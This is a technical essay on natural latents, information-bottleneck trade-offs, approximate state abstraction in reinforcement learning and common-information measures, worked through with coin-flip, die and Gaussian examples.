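Alice gets her guarantee if and only if she chooses a natural latent. A natural latent is sufficient because it is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, so Bob's determines hers to within this bound. It is necessary because Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both mediate. To be computable from whichever he uses, Alice's latent must be computable from each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling and slack.

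The conclusion is a bound on conditional entropy. If this entropy is low, some function gives the latent's correct value with high probability, because a standard inequality limits the best guess's probability of error to half the entropy in bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* cautions that low conditional entropy may not imply other senses of "approximately determined", and includes this one as an example, but the inequality shows that it is implied. The converse can fail badly. If a guess is right 99% of the time, but otherwise the latent is equally likely to have any of 2²⁰⁰ values, the entropy is more than 2 bits.

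### Two batches of coin flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median (whether most flips were heads), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches, Λ the bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median exactly, but the second determines it only approximately. If the second batch has 700 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too, whereas 505 heads would leave the first batch's majority uncertain. Averaged over all possible results of the second batch, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ′|X₂) is 0.058 bits. It is this small because 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias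 is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit.

With ε(mediation) = 0 and ε(redundancy) = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. This bound counts the 0.058 error twice, although one of the two redundancy errors is zero. Tracking the two errors separately, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest in an exercise, lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is about 0.041 bits, and someone who knew the bias would guess the median wrong only 1.3% of the time.

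The theorem gives a good bound here, but neither variable is a good natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them, which leaves a mediation error of about 2.9 bits. The bias mediates between the batches, but it is a real number of unlimited precision, so no batch can determine it and H(Λ|X₁) is infinite.

### Many observables

Wentworth and Lorell also consider 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. If each roll is an observable, redundancy does not hold even approximately, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. It is more realistic to require only that any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000. But the proven bound then grows with the number of observables, because each one may add a little information about the latent that the others lack. With n observables and exact mediation, the bound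 is nε if this weaker condition holds to within ε.

For Carol's coin, let Λ′ now record whether at least half of all 2,000 flips were heads, which is 1 bit of information. If we treat every flip as a separate observable, the other 1,999 flips determine Λ′ unless they contain exactly 999 heads, which has probability 1/2,000. So ε is 0.0005 bits. Multiplying by 2,000 observables gives a bound of 1 bit, which is useless because the uncertainty about Λ′ can't exceed 1 bit.

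Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables. With two batches of 1,000 flips, each batch determines Λ′ to within 0.029 bits, so the bound is 0.058 bits. Each slack is almost 60 times larger than before, but there are only two of them. Grouping helps whenever each group alone contains enough data to estimate the latent. This requirement is sensible for explaining why different minds share concepts, because people usually learn a concept such as temperature from many small pieces of evidence.

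### Trading one error for another

There are many compromises between the median and the exact bias, such as recording only which of several equal intervals contains the bias. For two batches of 1,000 flips, the approximate errors in bits are as follows.

| Intervals for the bias | Mediation error | Redundancy error, each batch | Total of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
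| 4 | 2.03 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.6 |

Finer intervals explain more of what the batches have in common but are harder to determine from either batch alone. *Daniel C's Shortform* describes the entropy of the latent as the parameter that controls this trade-off. An empty latent has no redundancy error and the largest mediation error. Among the best attainable latents, mediation error falls and redundancy error rises as entropy increases. If every error had to be below 1 bit, only the 16-interval latent would be accepted, and a threshold of half a bit would rule out all four latents.

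The deterministic redundancy condition also gives the exact bias an infinite error, because of digits that nobody could estimate. Earlier work on natural latents used a more lenient condition that only requires the two observables to give the same information about the latent. The errors are then I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁), the information each observable gives about Λ beyond what the other gives. A latent that meets this condition is called a stochastic natural latent because it may contain randomness that X₁ and X₂ don't determine. Adding an unrelated coin toss to Λ, for example, changes none of its errors.

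By this measure the exact bias does well, with no mediation error and redundancy errors of about half a bit each. More flips don't reduce the redundancy errors. Whether the batches contain a thousand flips or a million, adding the second batch to the first halves the variance of the estimate, which provides another half a bit of information about the bias. The information the batches share does grow, from 3.9 bits at a thousand flips to 8.9 at a million. The bias therefore becomes a better latent relative to the information there is to explain, but a fixed threshold in bits doesn't reflect this improvement.

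### Finding a latent by resampling

All these examples start with a promising latent and then check it. Ideally, a search using only the distribution of the observables would find a latent whose errors can't all be reduced at once. Wentworth and Lorell have remarked that these latents form a Pareto surface, on which reducing one error always increases another, and that a true optimum is difficult to compute. They settled for a construction that is worse than the best by at most a known factor.

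The construction redraws every observable at the same time, each from its distribution given all the others. Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of one die. To redraw the first batch, the construction samples a bias that fits the 1,000 rolls in the other two, then generates 500 new rolls with that bias. It redraws the second and third batches the same way, each with its own sampled bias. The 1,500 new rolls together are the latent. They keep whatever the original batches had in common, because that part of each batch can be predicted from the others, and replace the rest with fresh noise.

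For the constructed latent, the stochastic redundancy error also bounds the mediation error. If some other latent has small errors, the constructed latent's redundancy error is at most a weighted sum of those errors, with weights of 9 and 7. The proof needs at least three observables.

In a numerical test on normal variables, a latent that was known in advance had a redundancy error of 2.139 bits when a single observable had to stand in for all of them. The constructed latent had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001 bits, compared with practically zero for the known latent. The construction therefore matched the known latent without using it. But 2.1 bits is a large error, and the guarantee does not exclude a much better latent. Because of the weights, an error of 2.131 bits rules out only latents whose errors are both below about 0.13 bits. Under the weaker condition,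 where all the observables but one must suffice, both latents had an error of only 0.030 bits.

### Can a deterministic latent always replace a random one?

The stochastic definition of redundancy is more general than the deterministic one, but it gives a weaker guarantee of translation, because Bob's latent cannot be expected to determine Alice's private coin toss. According to the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, an earlier version of the paper used the stochastic definition and needed an awkward caveat throughout. Nobody would have to choose between the two definitions if every good stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good.

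When the errors are zero, the existence of a stochastic natural latent implies that a deterministic one exists. The possible pairs (x₁,x₂) fall into blocks that share no value of X₁ or X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent. When the errors are above zero, the blocks may overlap, as they do for a coin of unknown bias, where nearby biases produce overlapping results. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic latent with error ε implies a deterministic one with error of roughly ε, suggesting that 2ε or 3ε would be acceptable.

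That August they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which they believed gave a factor of 9. Its first step replaced Λ with a new latent sampled from the distribution of Λ given X₁ alone. This makes one redundancy error exactly zero, and the proof relied on a lemma stating that the other errors grow by at most a constant factor. Later steps merged values of the new latent until it became deterministic.

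The lemma was false. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found the flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. For example, let X₁ be a or b and X₂ be 0 or 1. The pairs (a,0) and (a,1) each have a probability of one in a million, and otherwise the pair is (b,0). Take Λ = X₂. Its only error is the uncertainty about X₂ when X₁ = a, which is two millionths of a bit. Now redraw Λ from X₁. When the pair is (a,0), the new latent equals 1 half the time, which is extremely unlikely given only that X₂ = 0. The redundancy error rises to about ten millionths of a bit, five times the original total, and this factor grows without limit as the rare pairs become rarer.

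This example is a counterexample to the step but not to the conjecture, since X₂ is itself a deterministic latent with an error of two millionths of a bit. The step fails because the Kullback–Leibler divergence weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution. An outcome that the original latent made rare may therefore add little to the divergence before the redrawing and much more after it.

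In October 2025, Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* made the step valid by measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their equal mixture and averages the results. This divergence is symmetric, and its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which the new proof uses. Under this measure, each error after redrawing is at most five times the sum of the original three. In the example above, the error falls slightly instead of rising fivefold.

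Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure elsewhere. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has a clear meaning as extra code length. It also adds up across independent parts of a system, and according to a reply in the discussion of *Natural Latents*, the paper's proofs use this property most heavily. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however large the system, so it can't add up in the same way.

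### From numerical evidence to a proof

Harwood and Gillen failed to prove the conjecture but collected evidence for it. They looked for distributions where the best deterministic latent had a much larger total error than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82 for two binary observables and about 1.79 for observables with three values each, although their search often got stuck in the three-valued case.

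They also noted that three simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has an error of I(X₁;X₂), a copy of X₁ has an error of H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ has an error of H(X₂|X₁). In many of their examples, the smallest of these errors was close to the lowest possible. But these three latents can't be enough for a general proof. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 200 random bits that agree on the first 100 and are otherwise independent. The shared 100 bits are an exact natural latent, yet all three simple latents have an error of 100 bits.

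Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models and the proof checker Lean. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* shows that for any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one with at most 1,771 times the total error. The same constant holds for observables with any finite number of values. Another researcher had already formalised the conjecture independently, and the proof worked for that version with small changes.

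Contributors to the discussion of the proof soon lowered the constant C to 698 and then to 96. They also extended the result to more than two observables, with a bound that depends on the number of observables. Finally, they showed that C must be at least 1.948, so the ratio of 1.82 was not the worst case.

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. It does not guarantee a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than the stochastic one's and whose redundancy errors are at most a constant factor larger. A reply written by the language model Claude Opus 5 gives a counterexample, using a latent much like the summary that is sometimes blank. Let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, and let Λ report X₁ with a probability of 1% and otherwise stay blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant latent has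 a slightly larger mediation error, 0.531 bits, and every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469 bits, about 100 times as much as Λ's. This ratio becomes arbitrarily large as Λ reports X₁ less often. A stochastic latent can achieve any tradeoff between those of two deterministic latents by selecting one of them at random, which a deterministic latent cannot do.

The theorem's usefulness depends on the constant C. For Carol's coin, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. But a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits, and 16 intervals reduce it to 1.6. The guarantee becomes informative only when the batches share more than 96 bits, which would take more than 10⁵⁸ flips per batch. If the true constant is close to 2, as Lorell expects from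 numerical experiments, about a hundred flips would be enough.

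## Is the curve a better model of approximate abstraction than a threshold?

When a summary depends on the input alone, an error threshold and the bottleneck curve measure the same error. The curve is better for deciding how much detail an abstraction should keep, while a threshold is better for proving what follows once someone has chosen an abstraction. Both measure error in bits, which is a weakness because the same number of bits can matter a lot for one decision and not at all for another.

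### Where slack appears on the graph

Sufficiency requires I(X;Y|T) to be zero, so the obvious way to relax it is to let this quantity be as large as some slack ε. By the identity behind the data processing inequality,

I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y).

The slack is therefore the vertical gap between a summary and the line of full relevance. *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) uses this identity to show that trading slack against rate is the ordinary bottleneck problem. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy define the bottleneck with a threshold, as the lowest rate among summaries whose relevance is at least α. Setting α = I(X;Y) − ε gives one point on the curve, and varying ε traces the rest.

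Wentworth and Lorell prove the natural-latent theorems for every value of ε, so ε isn't a fixed cut-off either. Anyone with a candidate latent can measure its errors and put them into the bound.

Both natural-latent conditions have a place on the graph. Let the observable X₁ be the input and X₂ the target, and let T depend on X₁ alone. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂) minus the relevance, which is the gap below the line of full relevance. In the stochastic version of redundancy, one error is zero and the other is

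I(T;X₁|X₂) = I(X₁;T) − I(T;X₂),

which is the rate minus the relevance. This is the gap below the other ceiling, "relevance = rate". An exact natural latent sits at the corner where the two ceilings meet. If we count the mediation error w times as heavily as the redundancy error, the weighted total is

I(X₁;T) − (1 + w) I(T;X₂) + a constant,

which is the bottleneck objective with β = 1 + w. For latents of this kind, the best trade-offs between the two errors are therefore the bottleneck curve itself. The result doesn't cover a latent such as the bias of a coin, which carries information about the second batch of flips that the first batch lacks.

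In the eight-input example, the predicted label is a good summary of X for predicting Y, with a mediation error of only 0.014 bits. But it isn't a concept that can be recovered from both X and Y, because Y is too noisy, and its redundancy error is 0.610 bits. An empty summary has a total error of 0.405 bits, so equal weights (β = 2) favour keeping nothing.

### Three tolerances for eight inputs

Suppose we want the hard summary of the eight inputs with the lowest rate for a given slack.

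| Slack allowed (bits) | Best hard summary | Rate (bits) | Actual slack (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Four classes, one for each pair | 2 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Three classes | 1.5 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | Two classes, the predicted label | 1 | 0.014 |

Two summaries tie in the middle row. One merges the inputs with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and keeps 0.2 and 0.1 apart, and the other does the reverse. Knowing either one leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, which is about 70 times the slack of either. A minimal sufficient statistic is unique up to relabelling, but this uniqueness is lost with even a small slack. Approximate natural latents do determine each other, but only because they must also be nearly redundant, and these two summaries are far from redundant.

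Random encoders break the tie. The best one with a slack of 0.01 bits has a rate of about 1.2 bits and blurs both distinctions equally. Among hard summaries, no value of β makes a three-class summary the sole optimum of the deterministic bottleneck's objective. Two classes are best when β is between about 2.6 and 70, and four are best above 70. The three-class summaries only tie with them at about 70, so a threshold can select summaries that no fixed exchange rate singles out.

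### Choosing an abstraction and reasoning with one

The curve has the advantage of showing how much relevance each bit adds. In this example, the first bit adds 0.390 bits of relevance and the second adds 0.014. Someone who sets the tolerance at 0.01 doesn't learn that raising it to 0.015 would shorten the summary by another half bit, or that every tolerance from 0.015 to 0.15 gives the same two-class summary. That stability is good evidence that two classes are a natural level of detail to stop at. Trying many tolerances would reveal this too, but that amounts to tracing the curve.

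A fixed tolerance also represents a different fraction of the information in different problems. A tolerance of 0.02 bits is 5% of the information the eight inputs carry about Y, but only 0.5% of the 3.9 bits that two batches of a thousand coin flips share.

Thresholds are more useful in proofs because errors add. If S loses ε₁ bits about Y and a summary T of S loses another ε₂, then T has lost exactly ε₁ + ε₂ in total. Translation between concepts works similarly. For any three latents A, B and C,

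H(A|C) ≤ H(A|B) + H(B|C),

so a chain of good translations is still fairly good. Optimality doesn't carry over in this way. With six evenly spaced inputs, for example, nobody can compute the best two-group summary from the best three-group one.

A guarantee with a threshold also covers every summary that meets the threshold. One person's latent can determine another's even if Alice and Bob solved different optimisation problems, or none at all. This matters for a theory of shared concepts, since people presumably didn't arrive at "temperature" by minimising a bottleneck objective. The optimum may also be infeasible to find. Computing the curve is NP-hard in general, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy think that solving the problem for complicated distributions "seems impossible (even numerically)", and that it is harder still from samples. Measuring the slack of a single summary is usually much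 easier.

### Merging states in reinforcement learning

Researchers have tried both approaches in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state of its environment. Merging states leaves the agent fewer to learn about, but it can hide differences that matter. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value Q*(s,a) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

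Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, use a threshold. One of their rules allows two states to merge only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for the merged problem then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in the original one. The proof has three steps:

1. Merging changes the value of each action by at most ε/(1 − γ).
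2. An agent that relies on the changed values may therefore choose an action that is worse by 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted mistakes gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The guarantee is general but very loose. In the experiments γ was 0.95, so no policy could earn more than 20. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers passengers, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of reward, though the bound allows a loss of 16 to 20.

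A more basic problem is that similarity to within ε is not transitive. Suppose the only action has values of 5.0, 5.8 and 6.6 in three states, and ε is 1. The middle state is similar to both others, but they are not similar to each other. The middle state could be grouped with either, so ε doesn't determine the groups. Abel and colleagues merged states greedily, which makes the groups depend on the order in which the states are considered, and they shuffled that order between trials.

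Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), notes that finding the smallest set of groups is NP-hard in general. Abel instead divides the range of values into buckets of width ε and merges states that share a bucket for every action. Sharing a bucket is transitive, the same bound on lost reward holds, and a simple algorithm finds the groups by checking every pair of states. But with k actions there can be up to 2ᵏ times as many groups as necessary, and the boundaries are arbitrary. With buckets of width 1, 5.99 and 6.01 fall in different buckets, while 5.01 and 5.99 share one.

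Intransitivity comes from comparing states two at a time. The slack in the bottleneck or in a natural latent is measured over a whole summary, so the problem doesn't arise, although ties are still possible.

In 2019 Abel and other colleagues tried the deterministic bottleneck instead, in work also included in the thesis. The input is the state and the target is the action an expert would take, so the method merges states in which the expert behaves similarly. On an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, β = 1 gave four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement, and these were enough to nearly match the expert. β = 20 gave many more groups but no further gain.

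An agent may fail to find a good policy even when the merged states allow one. Abel gives an example with a chain of three states, in which only the last offers a large reward. A tolerance of 0.1 allows the first two to merge. R-Max is a standard algorithm that tries every action a set number of times. In this example, it cycles through "left", "right" and "stay" without leaving the merged pair, so it never discovers the reward.

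### What a bit is worth

Two summaries with the same slack may not be equally useful. Suppose someone can either bet that Y = 1, which pays 1 if they are right and nothing otherwise, or take a certain 0.85. With the three-class summary that separates 0.9 from 0.8, they can tell when to bet and earn 0.8625 on average, whereas with the other three-class summary they can average no more than 0.85.

By Blackwell's theorem, one summary is at least as good as another for every decision about Y if and only if someone could produce the second from the first alone, perhaps by adding noise. The first summary then has at least as much relevance as the second, but a summary with at least as much relevance can still be worse for some decisions. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that we can treat as a choice between two summaries. The input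 is a pair of fair coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1, and the target depends on them as follows.

| First toss | Second toss | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, with equal chances |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Recording either toss alone has a rate of 1 bit. The first toss carries 0.311 bits about the target and the second carries 0.656, so the second is better by the bottleneck criterion. Suppose an agent has two actions, one with a reward of 1 if the target is 1 and the other with a reward of 1 if the target is 2. The agent earns 1/2 on average if it knows the first toss, but only 3/8 if it knows the second. Much of the second toss's extra information is about whether the target is 0, in which case neither action earns a reward.

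Le Cam's deficiency measures how far one summary falls short of another in Blackwell's sense. It is the smallest δ for which adding noise to the first summary can reproduce the second to within δ in total variation, for every value of Y. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Wang (2026) proves in *Complementary Information Sources* that the deficiency equals the largest payoff someone could lose by having the first summary instead of the second, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

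For the eight inputs, the deficiency of the two-class summary relative to the four-class one is 0.025. Someone who can bet on either value of Y or take a guaranteed 0.85 loses exactly this much by using the two-class summary instead, while someone who only has to guess Y loses nothing, even though the slack is 0.014 bits in both cases.

Wang's main result concerns people who can choose their source after they learn what they must decide. This choice helps with the tied three-class summaries because one is better for bets on Y = 1 and the other for bets on Y = 0. Access to both is therefore more useful than access to either alone, even if a person can consult only one at a time. A single point on the curve can't represent this flexibility.

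Banerjee and Montúfar use a different deficiency from Le Cam's. They fix a rule for predicting Y from the summary and ask how well it could reproduce p(y|x) with the best possible encoder. This deficiency is a gap in logarithmic loss, so it is still measured in bits. It can be zero even when the actual summary has lost information. In their example, X reports a fair coin toss but is blank a sixth of the time, and the summary copies X but blanks out a fifth of the remaining reports. The summary has lost a sixth of a bit, yet its prediction rule is as good as the original.

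A small slack does limit the loss in any decision. If the slack is ε bits and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that using T instead of X lowers the expected payoff by at most √(ε ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59√ε. For a slack of 0.01 bits, the limit is 0.059. Halving this limit requires cutting the slack to a quarter. This favours thresholds, since a small enough slack keeps the loss small for every decision with payoffs in this range, whereas a higher position on the graph may not be better for the decision at hand.

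The limit applies to a single decision, and small errors can accumulate when an agent acts repeatedly. Abel's thesis states that if a policy differs from the expert's by k bits on average, it loses at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. This is false as stated. Suppose the expert always stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.99, so the expert's value is 100. A copy of the expert leaves with probability 1% at each step and receives no reward from then on. The two policies differ by only 0.0145 bits, so the stated limit is about 17, but the copy loses about 50. The proof counts the loss from a wrong action now but omits the loss when the copy acts correctly now and goes wrong later.

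### How much detail can the data support?

When the probabilities are known, which point to choose on the curve depends on how scarce memory is and what the summary is for. Limited data is another reason to prefer a coarse summary, because each extra class adds another prediction to estimate.

Suppose we estimate p(Y=1) in each class from 100 observations of the eight inputs. Chance variation makes the classes look more different than they are, so the measured relevance is too high. On average it is about 0.40 bits for two classes, 0.43 for four and 0.46 for eight, while the true values are 0.390, 0.405 and 0.405. Someone who relied on these measurements would keep all eight inputs separate.

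Estimation errors have the opposite effect on new data. With K classes and m observations, they raise the average logarithmic loss by about K/(2m ln 2) bits. Moving from two classes to four gains 0.014 bits of relevance but adds about 1.44/m bits of estimation error, so it reduces the loss only with more than about 100 observations. With fewer, the predicted label gives better predictions than the minimal sufficient statistic. Shalizi and Crutchfield's objection that any single β is ad hoc has less force here, since the amount of data determines the level of detail. But the estimation error depends on the number of classes and not directly on the rate, so it doesn't determine one value of β for all problems.

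Shamir and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Their bound on the error in the estimated relevance depends on the number of classes in the summary, not the number of inputs, and shrinks roughly as log m/√m, where m is the sample size. A coarse summary of a huge input space can therefore be reliable even when most inputs never appear in the sample. In *How Many Clusters?* (2004), Susanne Still and William Bialek choose the number of classes by subtracting an estimate of the bias from the measured relevance and adding classes until the corrected figure stops rising.

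The four-room experiments show a similar effect in learning. Abel gave the merged states to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience. After 100 episodes, the agent with the β = 1 summary had done better than agents with coarser or finer summaries. With 1,000 episodes, Q-learning on the original states learned more slowly than the β = 1 version but eventually overtook every version with merged states. The best level of detail therefore rose with experience, as the calculation for the eight inputs suggests.

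An agent could also refine its abstraction as it learns. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, combines a family of summaries like the bottleneck's with an error bound. The distortion between two state–action pairs depends on how much their immediate rewards differ and how different the states they lead to are, so it measures effects on reward instead of bits about a target. Rosas proves that the error in the agent's estimated values is at most

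(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error bounds the loss caused by simplifying. More practice reduces only the learning error. Rosas therefore proposes that the agent start with a coarse summary and move to a finer one once the learning error is as small as the abstraction error. The threshold then changes with the agent's progress and determines where on the curve the agent should be. In tests on small problems with finite tables of states and actions, agents achieved near-optimal performance while discarding much of the information about both.

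## Can a bottleneck work without a chosen target?

Computing a bottleneck curve requires choosing Y, and a different Y gives a different curve. In the eight-input example, the minimal sufficient statistic for Y records which pair the input belongs to. Suppose a second agent sees the same inputs but only wants to know whether the input's number is odd or even. Its minimal sufficient statistic puts x₁, x₃, x₅ and x₇ in one class and the rest in another. The two statistics are independent, so neither can be computed from the other.

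The bottleneck's dependence on a chosen target is a problem for the claim that different minds find the same abstractions. If abstractions are bottleneck summaries, minds will share them only as far as they share targets. Natural latents avoid this problem because they treat all observables alike. Alice is guaranteed to be able to translate Bob's latent into hers, whatever either of them wants to predict. Several proposals try to remove the chosen target from the bottleneck as well.

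### Information that survives distance

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth suggests that most human abstractions summarise the information that is relevant far away. For example, the air across the room carries some information about a toaster's temperature, but hardly any about the motion of its individual atoms. Let M₀ be the state of the toaster and M₁, M₂, … the states of successive layers of air, where each state depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never rises as n grows, by the data processing inequality. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and the loss at each step approaches zero.

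If a step loses no information, then p(m₀|mₙ) = p(m₀|mₙ₊₁) for every pair of neighbouring states that can occur together. The map φ, which sends each state to its prediction about M₀, therefore has the same value in both layers. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Energy is such a constraint in an isolated box of gas, where the layers are moments in time. Chan, Lang and Jenner prove a formal version of the theorem, in which these minimal sufficient statistics converge along the chain.

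The constraint may hold only in the limit. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match an original, throwing the original away, cutting two copies of each copy, and so on. Each cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. The error in the average length of generation n, relative to the original, has variance σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ². If the original length is normal with standard deviation 3σ, the first generation carries 2.12 bits about it, and later generations never carry less than 1.66 bits. With only one copy per generation, the hundredth string carries 0.06 bits.

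This theorem involves no tradeoff. Information is lost with distance, and the result is a limit rather than a curve. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that most useful abstractions belong to finite distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Requiring exact sufficiency at a finite distance is also too strict: the minimal sufficient statistic for the hundredth string is its full length, although that carries only 0.06 bits. A bottleneck between M₀ and Mₙ would give a tradeoff curve at each distance. Schmitt and colleagues did something similar with time in place of distance.

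The theorem still has a target, M₀. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that M₀ stays fixed while n varies, so the theorem doesn't show that one summary of a nearby object is enough to predict everything far away. Two observers who predict M₀ from the same layer will have the same minimal sufficient statistic, but observers who divide the world into different layers may not. Wentworth has sketched an argument that every choice of layers leads to a function of the same redundant information, but Chan, Lang and Jenner were unsure whether it could be made into a proof.

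### What two variables share

Information theorists have two older answers that need only a pair of observables. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest variable that each observable determines by itself:

C_GK = the maximum of H(f(X₁)) over functions with f(X₁) = g(X₂) always.

In 1975, Aaron Wyner looked for the simplest variable that explains all the dependence between them:

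C_W = the minimum of I(Λ;X₁,X₂) over latents with I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.

So C_GK is the size of the largest exact redund, and C_W is the size of the smallest exact mediator. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) shows that neither changes if we replace each observable with a sufficient statistic for the other. Both therefore exclude useless detail, as the bottleneck does.

The mutual information is at least C_GK and at most C_W. *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives the formulas for the last two rows below.

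| Observables | C_GK (bits) | I(X₁;X₂) (bits) | C_W (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of image and its label, labels certain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with dogs and wolves, and cars and lorries, confused 20% of the time | 1 | 1.278 | 1.706 |
| Fair coin and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
| Two normal variables with correlation 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 1.585 |

For the coin, the simplest mediator is a hidden fair coin that both observables copy, each with an error rate of 5.3%. Explaining the correlation takes more information than the observables share.

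An exact natural latent exists only when C_GK, I(X₁;X₂) and C_W are equal. Such a latent is a function of each observable, so its entropy is at most C_GK, and it mediates between them, so its entropy is at least C_W. Therefore C_W ≤ C_GK, and since C_GK ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C_W, all three are equal. Conversely, let U be the largest shared function. Then I(X₁;X₂) = H(U) + I(X₁;X₂|U), so if H(U) = I(X₁;X₂), the last term is zero and U is a natural latent. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) gives the same condition for equality.

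Even a very small chance of error can break this condition. If an annotator has a one-in-a-million chance of labeling a wolf as a car, no function of the image always matches a function of the label, and C_GK in the second row drops from 1 bit to 0. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives the example of a fair coin and a copy that is replaced with a fresh toss 1% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.955 bits, but their C_GK is 0. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) notes that C_W, by contrast, varies continuously with the probabilities.

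### The price of a shared latent

Relaxing both definitions gives a trade-off among three errors: the mediation error and the two stochastic redundancy errors. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) studies the set of attainable error triples, called the region of tension, for use in cryptography. The region contains the origin when an exact natural latent exists. When both redundancy errors are zero, the smallest mediation error is I(X₁;X₂) − C_GK. When the mediation error is zero, the smallest total redundancy error is C_W − I(X₁;X₂).

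*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* links the errors with an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution:

total redundancy error = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + mediation error.

It follows from splitting the information in two orders, as in the proof of the data processing inequality. For a fixed mediation error, the best latent therefore carries the least information about the pair. If Λ depends on X₁ alone, this is the ordinary bottleneck with X₂ as the target. If Λ may depend on both observables, it is a relaxed version of Wyner's problem, which Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar had already solved for normal variables.

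For a correlation ρ, let r be the correlation that remains once Λ is known. The best attainable errors are

mediation error = −½ log₂(1 − r²) and each redundancy error = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)],

and moving r from 0 to ρ traces the whole curve. When ρ is 0.8, a perfect mediator has a redundancy error of 0.424 bits for each observable. Allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits lowers this to 0.258. All three errors are equal at 0.159 bits, so no latent has all of them below that. With the same mediation error, the best summary of X₁ alone has a total redundancy error of 0.85 bits instead of 0.32. Treating the observables alike therefore gives a considerably better latent than making one of them the input and the other the target.

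As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error of a perfect mediator rises toward half a bit per observable, then drops to zero when the observables become identical. The post concludes that a fully shared concept requires tolerating the most error when the observables agree almost perfectly. As with the bias of Carol's coin, though, the total redundancy error shrinks relative to the information the observables share, from 115% at ρ = 0.8 to about 22% at ρ = 0.999.

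When the observables have several independent features, the best latent reduces every correlation above some level r to r and leaves out features whose correlation is already below r. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, it includes the weaker feature only if the permitted mediation error is below 0.415 bits. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* predicts from this that shared concepts will lose components one at a time instead of blurring. The number of components changes in steps, but the information about each one shrinks smoothly to zero before it drops out, so the concept also blurs.

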